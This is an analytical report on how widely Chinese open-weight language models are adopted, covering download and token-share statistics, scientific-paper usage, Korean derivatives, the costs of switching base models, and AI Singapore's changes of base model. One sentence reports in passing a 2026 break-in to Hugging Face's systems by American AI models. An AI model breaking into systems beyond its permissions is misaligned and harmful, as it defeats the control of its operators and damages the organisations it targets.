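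If Llama's remaining users were attached to Meta rather than to particular models, many of them should have tried its new model, Muse Glimmer, quickly. It had 1.25 million downloads by about the end of November, according to 凤凰网科技's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Qwen3.5-35B, a model of similar size, had 2.1 million within two weeks of its release in February 2026. Llama had been gaining about 25 million downloads a month the previous winter, without any new models.

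Meta also released Muse Glimmer under the Apache licence, dropping the terms that critics of Llama disliked, but this did not bring a rush of users. One model in one size is limited evidence, and Meta may release others. So far, however, Llama's users seem to be people who use Llama 3.1 rather than people waiting for Meta's next release.

Other American companies have done somewhat better. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads in the same report. Inkling-2-Mini, from the start-up Thinking Machines, got 6,921 likes on the Hub in 13 days, a record for a Western model, but Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B got more than 13,000 in its first month.

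### A newcomer that succeeded

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are the best evidence that a company can enter this market quickly. OpenAI had released no open-weight language model for years before August 2025, when it published gpt-oss in two sizes. Interconnects reported that by the end of that year, the two models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's. By May 2026, they had 106 million downloads together. Mistral's entire catalogue had reached only 124 million by January 2026, more than two years after the release of Mistral 7B.

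Interest in gpt-oss also lasted. On Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric, which adjusts for model size, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after six months. More often, scores fall over time. MiniMax M2.1, from the Chinese start-up MiniMax, dropped from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after three months.

OpenAI had advantages that most newcomers lack. It already ran the world's best-known chatbot, and its model came close to the best Chinese open models in quality. Other entrants have grown slowly. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, Nvidia's open models gained 30.7 million downloads, the Allen Institute for AI's 14.8 million and IBM's 8.6 million. Interconnects called the adoption of several new Chinese labs' models "a rounding error".

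Fine-tuners may also be slower to switch to a newcomer's model than people who only run models. Even as more companies released open models in 2025, new fine-tunes became concentrated on models from five developers: Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. OpenAI's absence from that group could also be because gpt-oss is harder to fine-tune.

### Companies rise and fall faster than countries

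Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, so its figures show what happens when there is almost no lock-in. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens fell from as much as 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, when Xiaomi's month-old MiMo-V2-Flash was close behind. The combined share of Chinese models fell less, from at least 75.6% in June, when DeepSeek alone had that much, to 72.7% in January.

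DeepSeek's position fell steeply in seven months, but people had switched from one Chinese company to another. A government that cares only whether the leading models are Chinese had therefore lost almost nothing.

The order changed again in the autumn of 2026. The table shows OpenRouter's weekly rankings of all models, including closed ones, in trillions of tokens.

| Week in 2026 | First | Second | Third |
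|---|---|---|---|
| To 6 September | Tencent Hy4 preview, 14.7 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna, 12.9 | Z.ai GLM 5.3 Flash, 12.4 |
| Late September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.6 | Z.ai GLM 5.3 Flash, 16.3 | Space Bunny Alpha, nearly 14 |
| 5–11 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 41 | Z.ai GLM 5.3 Flash, 12.2 | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Flash, 11.5 |
| 16–22 November | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017, 65 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 15.4 | Z.ai GLM-5.3-Flash, 12.2 |

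In early September, the two Tencent models in the top ten of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* had slightly more tokens than DeepSeek's two. By late November, DeepSeek's top two models had 80.4 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 38%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. DeepSeek regained its lead with new models, and its users abandoned old versions just as readily. Weekly use of V4.1 Flash fell from 41 trillion tokens to 15.4 trillion once DeepSeek offered a successor.

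*Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026) reported that Space Bunny Alpha, which an anonymous developer put on OpenRouter in September, reached third place in less than a week. Some independent testers guessed that it came from MiniMax, but neither company confirmed this. People sent it nearly 14 trillion tokens without knowing who had made it or where. New models attract a lot of experiments, so this usage may not have lasted. Still, it suggests that many OpenRouter users care little about a model's nationality, which weakens the case that these rankings bring soft power.

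The country totals in the press seem to cover only the nine most-used models on OpenRouter. For the week to 22 November, Yicai Global reports 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones. Chinese models have 85% of that combined total, but it covers only 130 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processed. The October figures in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) also fit a count of nine models. Subtracting the five leading Chinese models from the Chinese total leaves 4.92 trillion tokens. This is just under the 5.02 trillion of the model in eighth place, so a single Chinese model in ninth place would account for the remainder.

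On this reading, Chinese models had at least 53% of all tokens in late November. The same calculation, using totals from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, gives minimums of 50% for the week of 5–11 October and 48% for 7–13 September. China's minimum share stayed close to half while first place passed from Tencent to DeepSeek. In the October week, five different Chinese companies held the top five places.

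Lambert and Brand's series leaves out closed models, so this is not a continuation of it. Chinese models had 72.7% of open-model tokens in January 2026 but, according to a CNBC figure that Chu cites, only 6–13% of all use on OpenRouter in February. In late November 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model among the nine most used. Chinese companies already dominated the open part of the market, and during 2026 they took a large part of the rest.

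It is also unclear whether every Chinese model in the rankings is open. 凤凰网科技 counts DeepSeek V4.1 Flash among the open models, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* records that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in September under its own licence. The status of Tencent's Hy4 preview and StepFun's Step 5 Preview, which came fourth in the October week, is less clear. Analysts in Chu's article attribute the Chinese lead to developers' growing use of "low-cost, open-weight models". That is plausible for DeepSeek, but a company can also offer a cheap model on OpenRouter without releasing its weights. Two of the ten leading entries in early September, from MiniMax and Nvidia, were free versions, so some of the traffic is due to price alone.

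### Is Qwen keeping its users?

Qwen is keeping its place as a base for new derivatives. By Hugging Face's autumn report, it had more than 170,000 in total, about as many as the daily rate from earlier in the year would have produced, so there is no sign that the rate has declined.

However, most of these derivatives are adapters, which take little work to make. In a Hugging Face table from around the middle of 2026, adapters made up 94,320 of Qwen's 134,553 derivatives. Google had the most full fine-tunes, with 32,433 against Qwen's 28,908 and Meta's 21,056. Google's figure covers 350 base models, probably including many that do quite different jobs from Qwen. But even with Google set aside, Qwen's lead is much smaller among full fine-tunes, which take the most work to replace.

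Qwen is also weaker among large models. DeepSeek has 47% of all-time downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, while Qwen has 44% of downloads of those below 10 billion. No Qwen, Llama or Mistral model appeared in OpenRouter's top ten in early September 2026. A model family can therefore be the usual choice for people who modify small models but be little used by people who pay to run large ones.

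Interconnects predicted in early 2026 that Qwen's lead would take a year or more to undo. Llama lost most of its share of new projects in nine months, which suggests that new projects could leave Qwen faster than that. Downloads would probably shift more slowly, because people would keep downloading Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, as they still do with Llama 3.1. By May 2026 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had more than twice as many downloads as its successor Qwen3-8B, so Qwen's users don't always move to its newer models.

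Alibaba has withheld the raw pretrained versions of some models, which gives fine-tuners a reason to look elsewhere because many prefer to start from those versions. Interconnects wrote that this, together with Llama's downfall, left people who fine-tune small and medium-sized models poorly served. Qwen's share of new derivatives still kept rising through February 2026, perhaps because no rival offered a better set of small models.

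China's share of new derivatives depends on Qwen far more than its position on OpenRouter does. In February 2026 Chinese models accounted for 70% of new derivatives, and Qwen alone accounted for 69%. No other Chinese developer had enough of a following among fine-tuners to make up the loss if they left Qwen for an American model family. Europe was in the same position in January 2024, when nearly all of its 58% share came from Mistral.

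## How widely are Chinese open models used outside China?

Chinese developers lead most worldwide counts of open models, but those counts combine users in China with users abroad. Downloads within China don't give Chinese companies or the Chinese government influence over foreigners. The studies that separate the two groups find use abroad, but at very different levels. In scientific papers by authors with no visible link to China, Chinese open models are a minority choice. In South Korea, about half of the new models that developers publish are built on a Chinese model.

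### Scientific papers

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text scientific articles for language models that researchers had used in their own work. Most of the effort went into distinguishing the models researchers had used from those they had only mentioned.

A program first searched for the names of 98 model families and found at least one in 339,787 papers. Some of these names have other meanings, such as Solar, which in most papers refers to energy from the sun. A classifier (a small model trained to sort text into categories) checked the passage around each ambiguous name and rejected false matches, which left 220,844 papers. A second classifier separated statements like "we evaluated this model" from statements like "earlier work evaluated this model". The model's name was hidden in each passage so that its popularity could not affect the classification.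 A third classifier removed disclosures that ChatGPT or a similar tool had helped with the writing. The final set had 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

The second classifier learned from 1,500 passages that a Chinese open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had labelled. On 150 passages that humans had also labelled, DeepSeek agreed with them about 92% of the time, and the classifier later matched DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time. Some papers are therefore in the wrong category, but errors of this size are unlikely to explain the large differences between groups of authors. (Dunivin works at the University of Stuttgart, so the study is itself a small example of a Chinese model in use at a European university.)

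About 40% of the papers used only one model family. These papers are better evidence of researchers' preferences, because a paper that compares ten models will include Qwen just because it is prominent. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 22.0% of single-family papers. OpenAI's GPT models were still first with 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023. Llama had 8.6%, DeepSeek 3.0% and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 0.7%. In papers that used several families, Qwen had nearly caught up with GPT, at 62.1% against 64.6%.

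To find out who was choosing Chinese models, Dunivin looked at the first and last authors of 48,129 single-family papers with country data. Chinese institutions accounted for 28.9% of them. Another 11.5% had a first or last author with a Chinese name but no Chinese affiliation. A statistical model then estimated how likely each group was to choose a Chinese open model, another open model or a closed one. It adjusted for research field because Chinese authors publish more in fields where open models are popular. For each kind of open model *k*, the equation was

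log(P(k) / P(closed)) = αₖ + βₖ × group + fₖ(date) + γₖ(field)

Here P is the probability of choosing a model of that kind, and α is a baseline. The terms f and γ account for date and field, so β measures how much a link to China shifts the choice of model when comparing papers from the same time and field. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| First or last author | Chinese open model, 2023 | Chinese open model, 2026 | Other open model, 2026 |
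|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| Chinese name, no Chinese affiliation | 0.6% | 15.4% | About 18.5% |
| No observed link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Authors at Chinese institutions were four times as likely as authors with no link to China to rely on a Chinese open model. They chose other countries' open models slightly less often than everyone else did, so a general preference for open models doesn't explain the difference. Price, language, access and institutional support could all contribute, but Dunivin could not separate their effects.

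Use of Chinese open models by authors with no link to China grew about thirtyfold in three years. But most of these authors chose closed models, and they were twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open model as a Chinese one.

The exact figures are uncertain because many papers lack country data. Only about 1,400 of the 3,544 single-family Qwen papers from 2026 (39.5%) had it. Among 2026 papers without Chinese-named authors, Dunivin could identify a country for 81.4% of those using closed models but only 67.2% of those using open ones, so the true level of foreign use is probably somewhat above 9.2%. Coverage was lowest, at 56.0%, for papers by Chinese-named authors who used open models, which suggests that the 37.1% figure is also too low.

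### What this does to worldwide figures

A worldwide share averages use inside and outside China, so it depends on how much of the sample is Chinese. Chinese institutions wrote 24.8% of the 2026 papers in Dunivin's sample. Their rate of Chinese open model use was 37.1%, so they contributed about nine percentage points to the worldwide share. The other papers contributed seven or eight points, which means a little over half of the use behind the worldwide figure came from institutions in China.

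The overall share can also rise without anyone outside China changing models, if Chinese institutions write more of the papers. If they had written half of them, with the same probabilities, the share would have been about 24% instead of 17%.

Most of the headline figures for open models don't show where the users are. In *Hugging Face CEO*, Stan (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says China is winning in open models. Stan also cites the familiar figure that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads, which is based on the developer's country, not the downloader's. Hugging Face has also reported that most of the trending models created in 2025 were Chinese or derived from Chinese models, but this doesn't show who made them popular. However, Hugging Face's counts mostly exclude people in mainland China, though Chinese companies with offices or servers abroad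 may still use the site.

The largest headline figure is the least informative about foreign use because it doesn't separate downloads in China from downloads abroad. China's industry ministry put cumulative downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion by July 2026, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The article presents this total as evidence of reach "among developers worldwide".

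### South Korea

South Korean developers have adopted Chinese base models much faster. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, analysed 7,939 language models from 1,993 Korean accounts on Hugging Face. All were derivatives, meaning existing models that someone had trained further or adapted for a particular use. Choi did the study for Rockbridge Network Korea, a private think tank that published the results on 16 October 2026. The fullest press account is 이 (2026), *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중*.

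Chinese models were the base for 1.2% of new Korean derivatives in 2023, 7.2% in 2024 and 22.0% in 2025. From January to August 2026, they were the base for 49.3% of 1,845 new derivatives. Nearly all of this gain came from the American share, which fell from 79.5% in 2023 to 35.9% in 2026. Korean models were the base for 14.9% in 2026.

Almost all of the models built on Chinese bases, 864 of roughly 910, used Qwen. DeepSeek, though well known in Korea, was the base for only 19. Google's Gemma had 14.7% of the total and Llama 13.8%, both ahead of the leading Korean family, LG's Exaone, with 9.3%. Choi attributes Qwen's popularity to its range of sizes, wide language coverage and many development tools.

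Qwen's dominance limits the effect of some recent licence terms that bar use in South Korea. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, found in December that some open-weight models from Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax have such terms. Fewer than 30 of the 1,845 models are based on Chinese models other than Qwen and DeepSeek, so the terms could apply to few published Korean models.

Chinese models had a smaller share of derivatives in Korea than worldwide. They were the base for 63% of new fine-tunes on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In Korea, they were the base for 22.0% of derivatives that year. Lambert and Brand put the worldwide share at 70% in February 2026, well above Korea's for 2026. Korea's own models explain part of the difference, since without them China's share of the Korean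 total would be 58%. The rest could be because the worldwide counts include Chinese developers, or because the counts use different rules about which derivatives to include.

The number of published derivatives also doesn't show how many businesses rely on them. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) refers to services in its title, but Choi counted models on a sharing site, where many uploads are experiments. Lee quotes an industry official who links Qwen's rapid adoption to "lightweight experiments and day-to-day development work".

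Choi's other evidence shows much less commercial use. No Chinese service was among Korea's ten most-used chatbot apps in July 2026, and the public code of 36 major Korean companies on GitHub, a site for sharing software, didn't mention Chinese models. *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模* (李 and 唐, 2026) reports that none of 102 small and medium-sized firms said they were using Chinese AI services. But 14 of 57 individual developers had GitHub code involving Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher whom 李 and 唐 interviewed, accepts that the 49.3% doesn't mean half of Korean firms have put Chinese AI into their commercial systems. Liu thinks the sharing site shows what developers choose for technical reasons, while the survey shows what companies have formally bought and approved.

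The survey and the code search could both miss some commercial use, because a manager may not know which model a contractor used and large companies keep most of their code private. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) cites an official at a Korean start-up who said the company mainly uses Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic.

### Why the two studies differ

The Korean figure of 49.3% looks hard to reconcile with Dunivin's 9.2%, but much of the gap comes from what each study counts. Nobody outside OpenAI can publish a derivative of a closed GPT model, so closed models are absent from Choi's count, while most authors without a link to China chose one. Leaving closed models out of Dunivin's figures gives

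China's share of open models chosen = 9.2 / (9.2 + 18.5) = 33%

The same calculation gives 71% for authors at Chinese institutions. The figure for foreign scientists is then 33% instead of 9%, compared with 49% for Korean developers.

Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference, because research takes months to appear in print. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024, but its share of single-family papers peaked in 2025. Many researchers who published in early 2026 must have picked their models in 2025, when the Chinese share of new Korean derivatives was still 22.0%. If papers follow the same path as derivatives, the Chinese share of foreign scientists' papers should keep rising.

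Dunivin also treats all authors with no link to China as one group, whether they are from the United States, Europe, India or elsewhere. The share for the whole group is 9.2%, but it could be as high as Korea's in some countries and close to zero in others.

Price is the usual explanation for Chinese models' success in Korea, and it probably matters more to companies than to scientists. A researcher may run a few thousand prompts once and prefer a model that reviewers know, while a company with a popular chatbot pays for every answer. Choi found that output from Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as output from comparable top models, but running a complete set of benchmark tests cost about a quarter as much. If output were the only cost, the Chinese models must have produced about 8.5 times as much text (34/4) to complete the same tests.

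These price differences don't explain why a Korean developer would fine-tune Qwen instead of Gemma or Llama. All three are free to download, and models of equal size cost about the same to run on one's own machine. Choi's other reasons, such as the range of sizes and the tools, are more convincing here.

The reputation of Chinese models discourages companies from using them. In Choi's survey, 80.2% of firms cited data leaks as a reason for not using them and 67.7% cited unclear handling of personal data, while only 31.3% cited quality. Leaks are a more reasonable concern with a Chinese app or a service hosted in China than with downloaded weights, but a company may still avoid the weights if it expects customers or regulators to object. An individual developer who publishes an experiment has fewer such objections to worry about, which is consistent with the contrast between the 102 firms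 and the 57 individuals.

### American models with Chinese bases

Hugging Face found that most new American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were built on Chinese models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article published by 华尔街见闻 and written by the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent, describes this as Americans copying China's homework.

That description is misleading because the finding counts fine-tunes and conversions together. Conversions only change a model's precision, file format or fit with a particular chip, which mostly makes it easier for other people to run, whereas a company that fine-tunes a Chinese model for its own product has invested in it.

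Much of the American activity seems to consist of converting existing models. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD published the most new models in 2026, with more than 200 each. Hugging Face found that many of these were versions optimised for the companies' own chips, so they partly serve to promote the hardware. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but no original model above 100 billion parameters. A single Chinese model can also account for several such uploads, each for a different chip or level of precision.

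Conversions are weak evidence that AMD depends on China, because it could convert an American model just as easily if customers wanted one. They suggest that AMD expects customers to want Chinese models. A converted model may also spread more of the original developer's training than a fine-tuned one, because nobody has tried to train it to do anything new.

American companies had few American alternatives at this size. Besides Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, the main ones were Inkling, a 952-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines, and Trinity-Large from the start-up Arcee AI. The largest Chinese release had at least 754 billion parameters in every month, while the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. Many of the American conversions may therefore reflect a shortage of American models more than an attachment to Chinese ones, and a few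 releases could end that shortage.

### Companies that use Chinese models

The clearest named case from Korean industry is Naver Cloud, part of the internet group Naver. It was competing in a government programme to develop home-grown AI models and reduce dependence on foreign technology. The programme has received about 200 billion won ($151 million) in support. Moon reports that it eliminated Naver Cloud in 2026 because the company's entry used components from Qwen. Naver Cloud is a large company with its own AI researchers, but it had still found parts of Qwen worth using.

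Hugging Face also used a Chinese model when it investigated a 2026 break-in to its systems by American models, according to Stan. This suggests the company trusted a Chinese model with sensitive work, though a single investigation doesn't show a lasting commitment.

In both cases, the use became public because something unusual happened. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers has little reason to announce it, especially where customers distrust Chinese technology, so counting known products likely understates commercial use. Counts of published derivatives overstate it because they include experiments that nobody runs.

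Korea may also be unusual. Its companies offer capable models, which were the base for 14.9% of new derivatives there, and its government is funding more. Developers in a country without such models might rely more on Qwen, or they might stay with Gemma or Llama. Elsewhere in Asia, AI Singapore decided to build on Qwen for an official project, but one project doesn't show what most developers in the region use. Choi's method would work for Japan, India, Europe or Africa, since it only requires identifying the Hugging Face accounts from a place and recording the base of each model they publish.

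## How hard is it to switch from one base model to another?

People who doubt that open models create lock-in usually start from Turtel's point that language models take in and return ordinary language. Any language model can take a request to summarise a contract and return a summary that a person or a program can read. *Why Are All the Top Local AI Models Chinese?*, a blog post by a developer whose software automatically rotates between AI suppliers, concludes that "the switching cost is zero".

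Switching base models takes almost no work for someone who only sends prompts. Users who have built more around a model have more to redo, ranging from a single line of code to months of training, testing and official approval.

### Prompts and agents

A model is easiest to replace when a hosting company runs it. On OpenRouter, a buyer switches by changing the model name in their software's requests, then pays the new developer's posted price plus a small fee, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Companies that run open models on their own machines can often switch the same way, because popular programs for running them accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API. VKTR, a trade publication, notes that many businesses also use gateways, programs that route each task to a suitable model. A company with a gateway can change models in one place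 instead of in every application.

Carefully tuned prompts take more work to move. A developer may have spent weeks adjusting instructions until one model reliably returned a table in the right format. A different model might add a polite sentence before the table, and the program that reads it would fail. Developers usually catch such problems by running a few hundred real requests through both models and comparing the answers. A company that already has a set of test requests may need only a few days, while one without it has to write the tests first.

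Agents are harder still to switch, because the model has to operate other software. To search a database, for example, the model writes a request in a fixed format, which a program has to recognise and carry out. The details can change even within one model family. According to a comment in the sample code for AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, which is built on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, Qwen3.6 doesn't support the short prompt command that turned off step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3.

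The same page seems to contain an example of an agent failing in this way. A user asks in Malay for a four-room flat near Tampines for under $500,000, and for an estimate of the monthly loan payments. The agent should search the listings and calculate the payments, but its printed final answer is just "Tampines", "4-room" and "500000". Most likely, the model wrote its search request in a format that the program didn't recognise, so the program mistook the request for the answer. A programmer could fix this quickly after noticing it, but a company with dozens of agents would have to find every such mismatch before its customers did.

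### Fine-tuned models and adapters

A company that has fine-tuned a model can take its training examples to a new base, but it has to repeat the training. This is clearest for adapters. The most common kind, called LoRA, works on the grids of numbers (matrices) that hold a model's weights. If *W* is one of these matrices, the adapter consists of two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, and the adapted model uses

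W′ = W + BA

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and therefore about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter adds only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number of weights in *W*.

The adapter takes little compute to train but works only with the *W* it was trained for. Another family's matrices often have different dimensions, which makes the addition impossible. Even if the dimensions match, the two models were trained separately, so a weight in the same position has a different function in each. Adding the old *BA* to the new weights would change the new model's behaviour unpredictably.

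An adapter made for Qwen won't work on Llama or Gemma, but its owner can usually train a replacement on the old examples in hours or days. An owner who no longer has the examples can ask the old model a few thousand questions and train the new model to imitate its answers. About 70% of the Qwen derivatives in Hugging Face's mid-2026 table were adapters, and most of their makers could probably replace them without much expense. Counting derivatives therefore makes leaving Qwen look harder than it would be for fine-tuners.

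Larger fine-tuning projects have a further problem because the best training data depend partly on what the base model has already learned. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how AI Singapore adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Southeast Asian languages. The team found that Gemma had probably already been trained on the best public texts in widely used languages, so new Indonesian texts helped more than repeating familiar ones. A different base model will have been trained on different texts, so a team that switches may need to repeat these experiments.

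### Embedding models

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A company's search system stores a vector for each document. When someone types a query, the system computes the query's vector and looks for the documents with the closest vectors.

A company that switches embedding models has to process its entire document collection again before it can use the new model for any searches. The two models assign different vectors to the same text, so comparing a query vector from the new model with document vectors from the old one gives meaningless results. A chatbot's owner, by contrast, can try a new model on 1% of customers without changing anything else.

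The processing itself may be cheap. For example, a company with 100 million passages of 500 tokens each would have to process 50 billion tokens, which would cost $1,000 at an assumed price of two cents per million tokens. The company would probably spend more on staff time, since engineers would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while and reset any rule that depends on a similarity score.

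This suggests another reason old embedding models last so long. If the old model finds the right document nearly every time, a new one can't improve much on it, so switching isn't worth even a small amount of work. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that no model published in 2026 was among the year's 25 most downloaded, and only one of those 25 was also among the 25 most liked. The firm concludes that "integration creates persistence". Integration is probably part of the explanation, but automated downloads and satisfied users would produce the same pattern.

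### Hardware, skills and approval

Companies that run large models on their own hardware often speed them up by tuning kernels, the small programs that perform a model's calculations on a particular type of chip. A model with a different internal design may need different kernels. Sharma writes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, not years, so the extra work is usually modest.

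theCUBE Research argues that lock-in can move down from models to compilers, kernels and file formats. This kind of lock-in benefits the supplier of the chip or software, who may have no connection with the model's developer. It helps the developer only if the same supplier controls several of these layers, as when a company bundles its models with chips and cloud contracts.

Most staff skills carry over too. An engineer who has learned to fine-tune Qwen can use the same methods on Gemma, but their knowledge of Qwen's quirks won't transfer. Sharma thinks switching could become harder if fine-tunes, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese model families faster than users can migrate.

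Getting official approval for the new model may be the hardest part of switching. A hospital that has tested a model on its patients' records, or a bank whose risk department has reviewed one, can't assume that a different model will make the same mistakes. Repeating the review could take months, even if the engineers finish their part in a week.

However, much of this cost ties the user to a particular model rather than to its developer. The bank would also have to review the developer's next release. When it is time to upgrade, the developer's advantage over rivals is only

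advantage = cost of moving to a rival − cost of moving to the developer's next model

If moving from Llama 3.1 to Qwen would cost $40,000 and moving to a newer Meta model would cost $35,000, Meta's advantage is only $5,000. This could help explain why people kept downloading Llama 3.1 but showed little interest in Meta's later open models, Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer.

### When switching is worth the cost

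A user gains by switching when

g × T > S

Here *g* is the monthly gain from the new model, in lower costs or better results. *T* is the number of months the user expects to keep the new model, and *S* is the one-time cost of switching.

Suppose a company could save $6,000 a month by moving its customer-service software to a cheaper model, and the move would cost $40,000 in training, testing and staff time. The company would recover that cost in about 6.7 months. If it kept the new model for a year, it would save $32,000 after switching costs. If it expected to replace the new model after four months, it would save only $24,000, less than the cost of the move, and should keep its current model.

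Rapid progress in AI therefore both encourages and discourages switching. Better models raise *g*, but the prospect of even better ones soon shortens *T*. A company might sensibly ignore two good releases and switch to the third. While it waited, it would be locked in by this report's definition, even though it could afford to leave at any moment.

The rule also shows how far a supplier can fall behind before its users leave. With a switching cost of $40,000 and a planning period of a year, the company will tolerate a model that costs up to 40,000 / 12 ≈ $3,300 a month more than the best alternative. Heavy users will tolerate a smaller gap as a share of their spending, because the gain from switching usually grows with traffic while much of the cost doesn't. If the company had ten times the traffic and the same switching cost, it would save $60,000 a month by switching and recover its costs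 in about 20 days. Lock-in should therefore be strongest among organisations with complex systems and little traffic.

For a new project, *S* is close to zero, so even a slightly better model is worth choosing. This fits Llama's decline, when developers quickly stopped choosing it for new projects but downloads of the old models continued. Open weights also remove one common reason to switch. A company that sells access to a closed model can retire an old version and force its users to switch, but anyone who has downloaded Llama 3.1 can keep running it indefinitely.

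### AI Singapore changes bases

AI Singapore, the national research programme, has switched base models several times while building its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) describes the best-known switch, in November 2025, as a move off Meta's model family. The programme's own documents show a more complicated history. Most of the history below comes from AI Singapore's *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*, a project page that lists each model's base.

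| SEA-LION version | Base models |
|---|---|
| 1 | None; AI Singapore trained its own models from scratch |
| 2 | Llama 3 |
| 3 | Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 |
| 3.5 | The Llama-based models from version 3 |
| 4 | Gemma 3, Qwen3 and the Swiss model Apertus |
| 4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 |
| 4.8 (September 2026) | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |

AI Singapore used Google's models alongside Meta's before it adopted Qwen, and it kept using Google's afterwards. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, confirmed that SEA-LION version 4.5 had both Qwen and Gemma bases. Four months later the programme added Nvidia's models. *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore* (2026), from the catalogue LLM Reference, lists a version 5 from November, with models built on Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma.

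The programme stopped building its main models on Llama. But it based one of the SEA-Guard safety filters it released in February 2026 on its Llama model from version 3. So an organisation can leave a model family for its main work and still use the old models for other purposes.

The team seems to have made many of these choices for technical reasons. William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, said in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that Gemma's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, worked better than others on the region's languages. The team later chose Gemma 3 partly because it could handle images and long documents. The team also deliberately keeps several base models. In GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, the programme's head of partnerships,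 called this a "multi-architectural strategy" and said the team was expanding it.

The data were the easiest part to carry over. AI Singapore used its SEA-Instruct-2602 dataset of example instructions and answers to adapt Qwen3.6 in May, and reused part of it for Nemotron 3 in September. It also kept SEA-HELM, its test suite for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) reports that the team drew about 100 billion tokens from a collection of more than a trillion for the Qwen3 model in version 4. That was less than 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

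The amount of extra training varied a good deal between base models. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper about another Southeast Asian model, reports that the large Gemma 3 version was trained on roughly 500 billion extra tokens in 11 languages, and the Qwen3 version on roughly 100 billion in seven.

The best data on how much computing a switch takes come from the move to Nvidia's models. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's technical report, gives the number of Nvidia H200 chips (GPUs) and the hours used in each stage. The base model was first trained on more text (continued pretraining), then trained to follow instructions (post-training). Multiplying chips by hours gives the following totals.

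| Model size | Continued pretraining | Post-training | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 32 × 114.23 = 3,655 | 72 × 12 = 864 | 4,519 |
| 120 billion parameters | 32 × 186.65 = 5,973 | 112 × 24 = 2,688 | 8,661 |

The post-training figures are approximate because the number of chips changed during the run. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the roughly 13,180 GPU-hours for both models would cost about $40,000. SEA-LION is part of a S$70 million national programme (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*), so the final training runs would have used less than a thousandth of that budget.

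The full cost of switching was certainly higher, because these totals leave out failed runs, small-scale experiments, data preparation, testing and salaries. The model card for the Qwen-based version 4.5 lists 41 team members, and a few months' work by even a handful of them would cost more than the computing.

AI Singapore also had to accept a poorer fit with some languages. It kept Nvidia's tokenizer, because changing it would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous one. At the same price per token, a customer would pay about five times as much for the same Tamil text, and only about a fifth as much text would fit into the model's memory for a conversation. These drawbacks continue after the switch, so in the switching rule they reduce *g* rather than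 adding to *S*.

The new training raised the 120-billion-parameter model's overall SEA-HELM score from 49.3 to 63.4 and its Tamil score from 21.8 to 56.4. The smaller model improved less and got worse at some tasks. For example, its score for following instructions in Indonesian fell from 88.1 to 80.3. *SEA-LION-v4.8* compares the new models only with Nvidia's originals, so these results don't show whether someone who uses the Qwen version would gain by switching.

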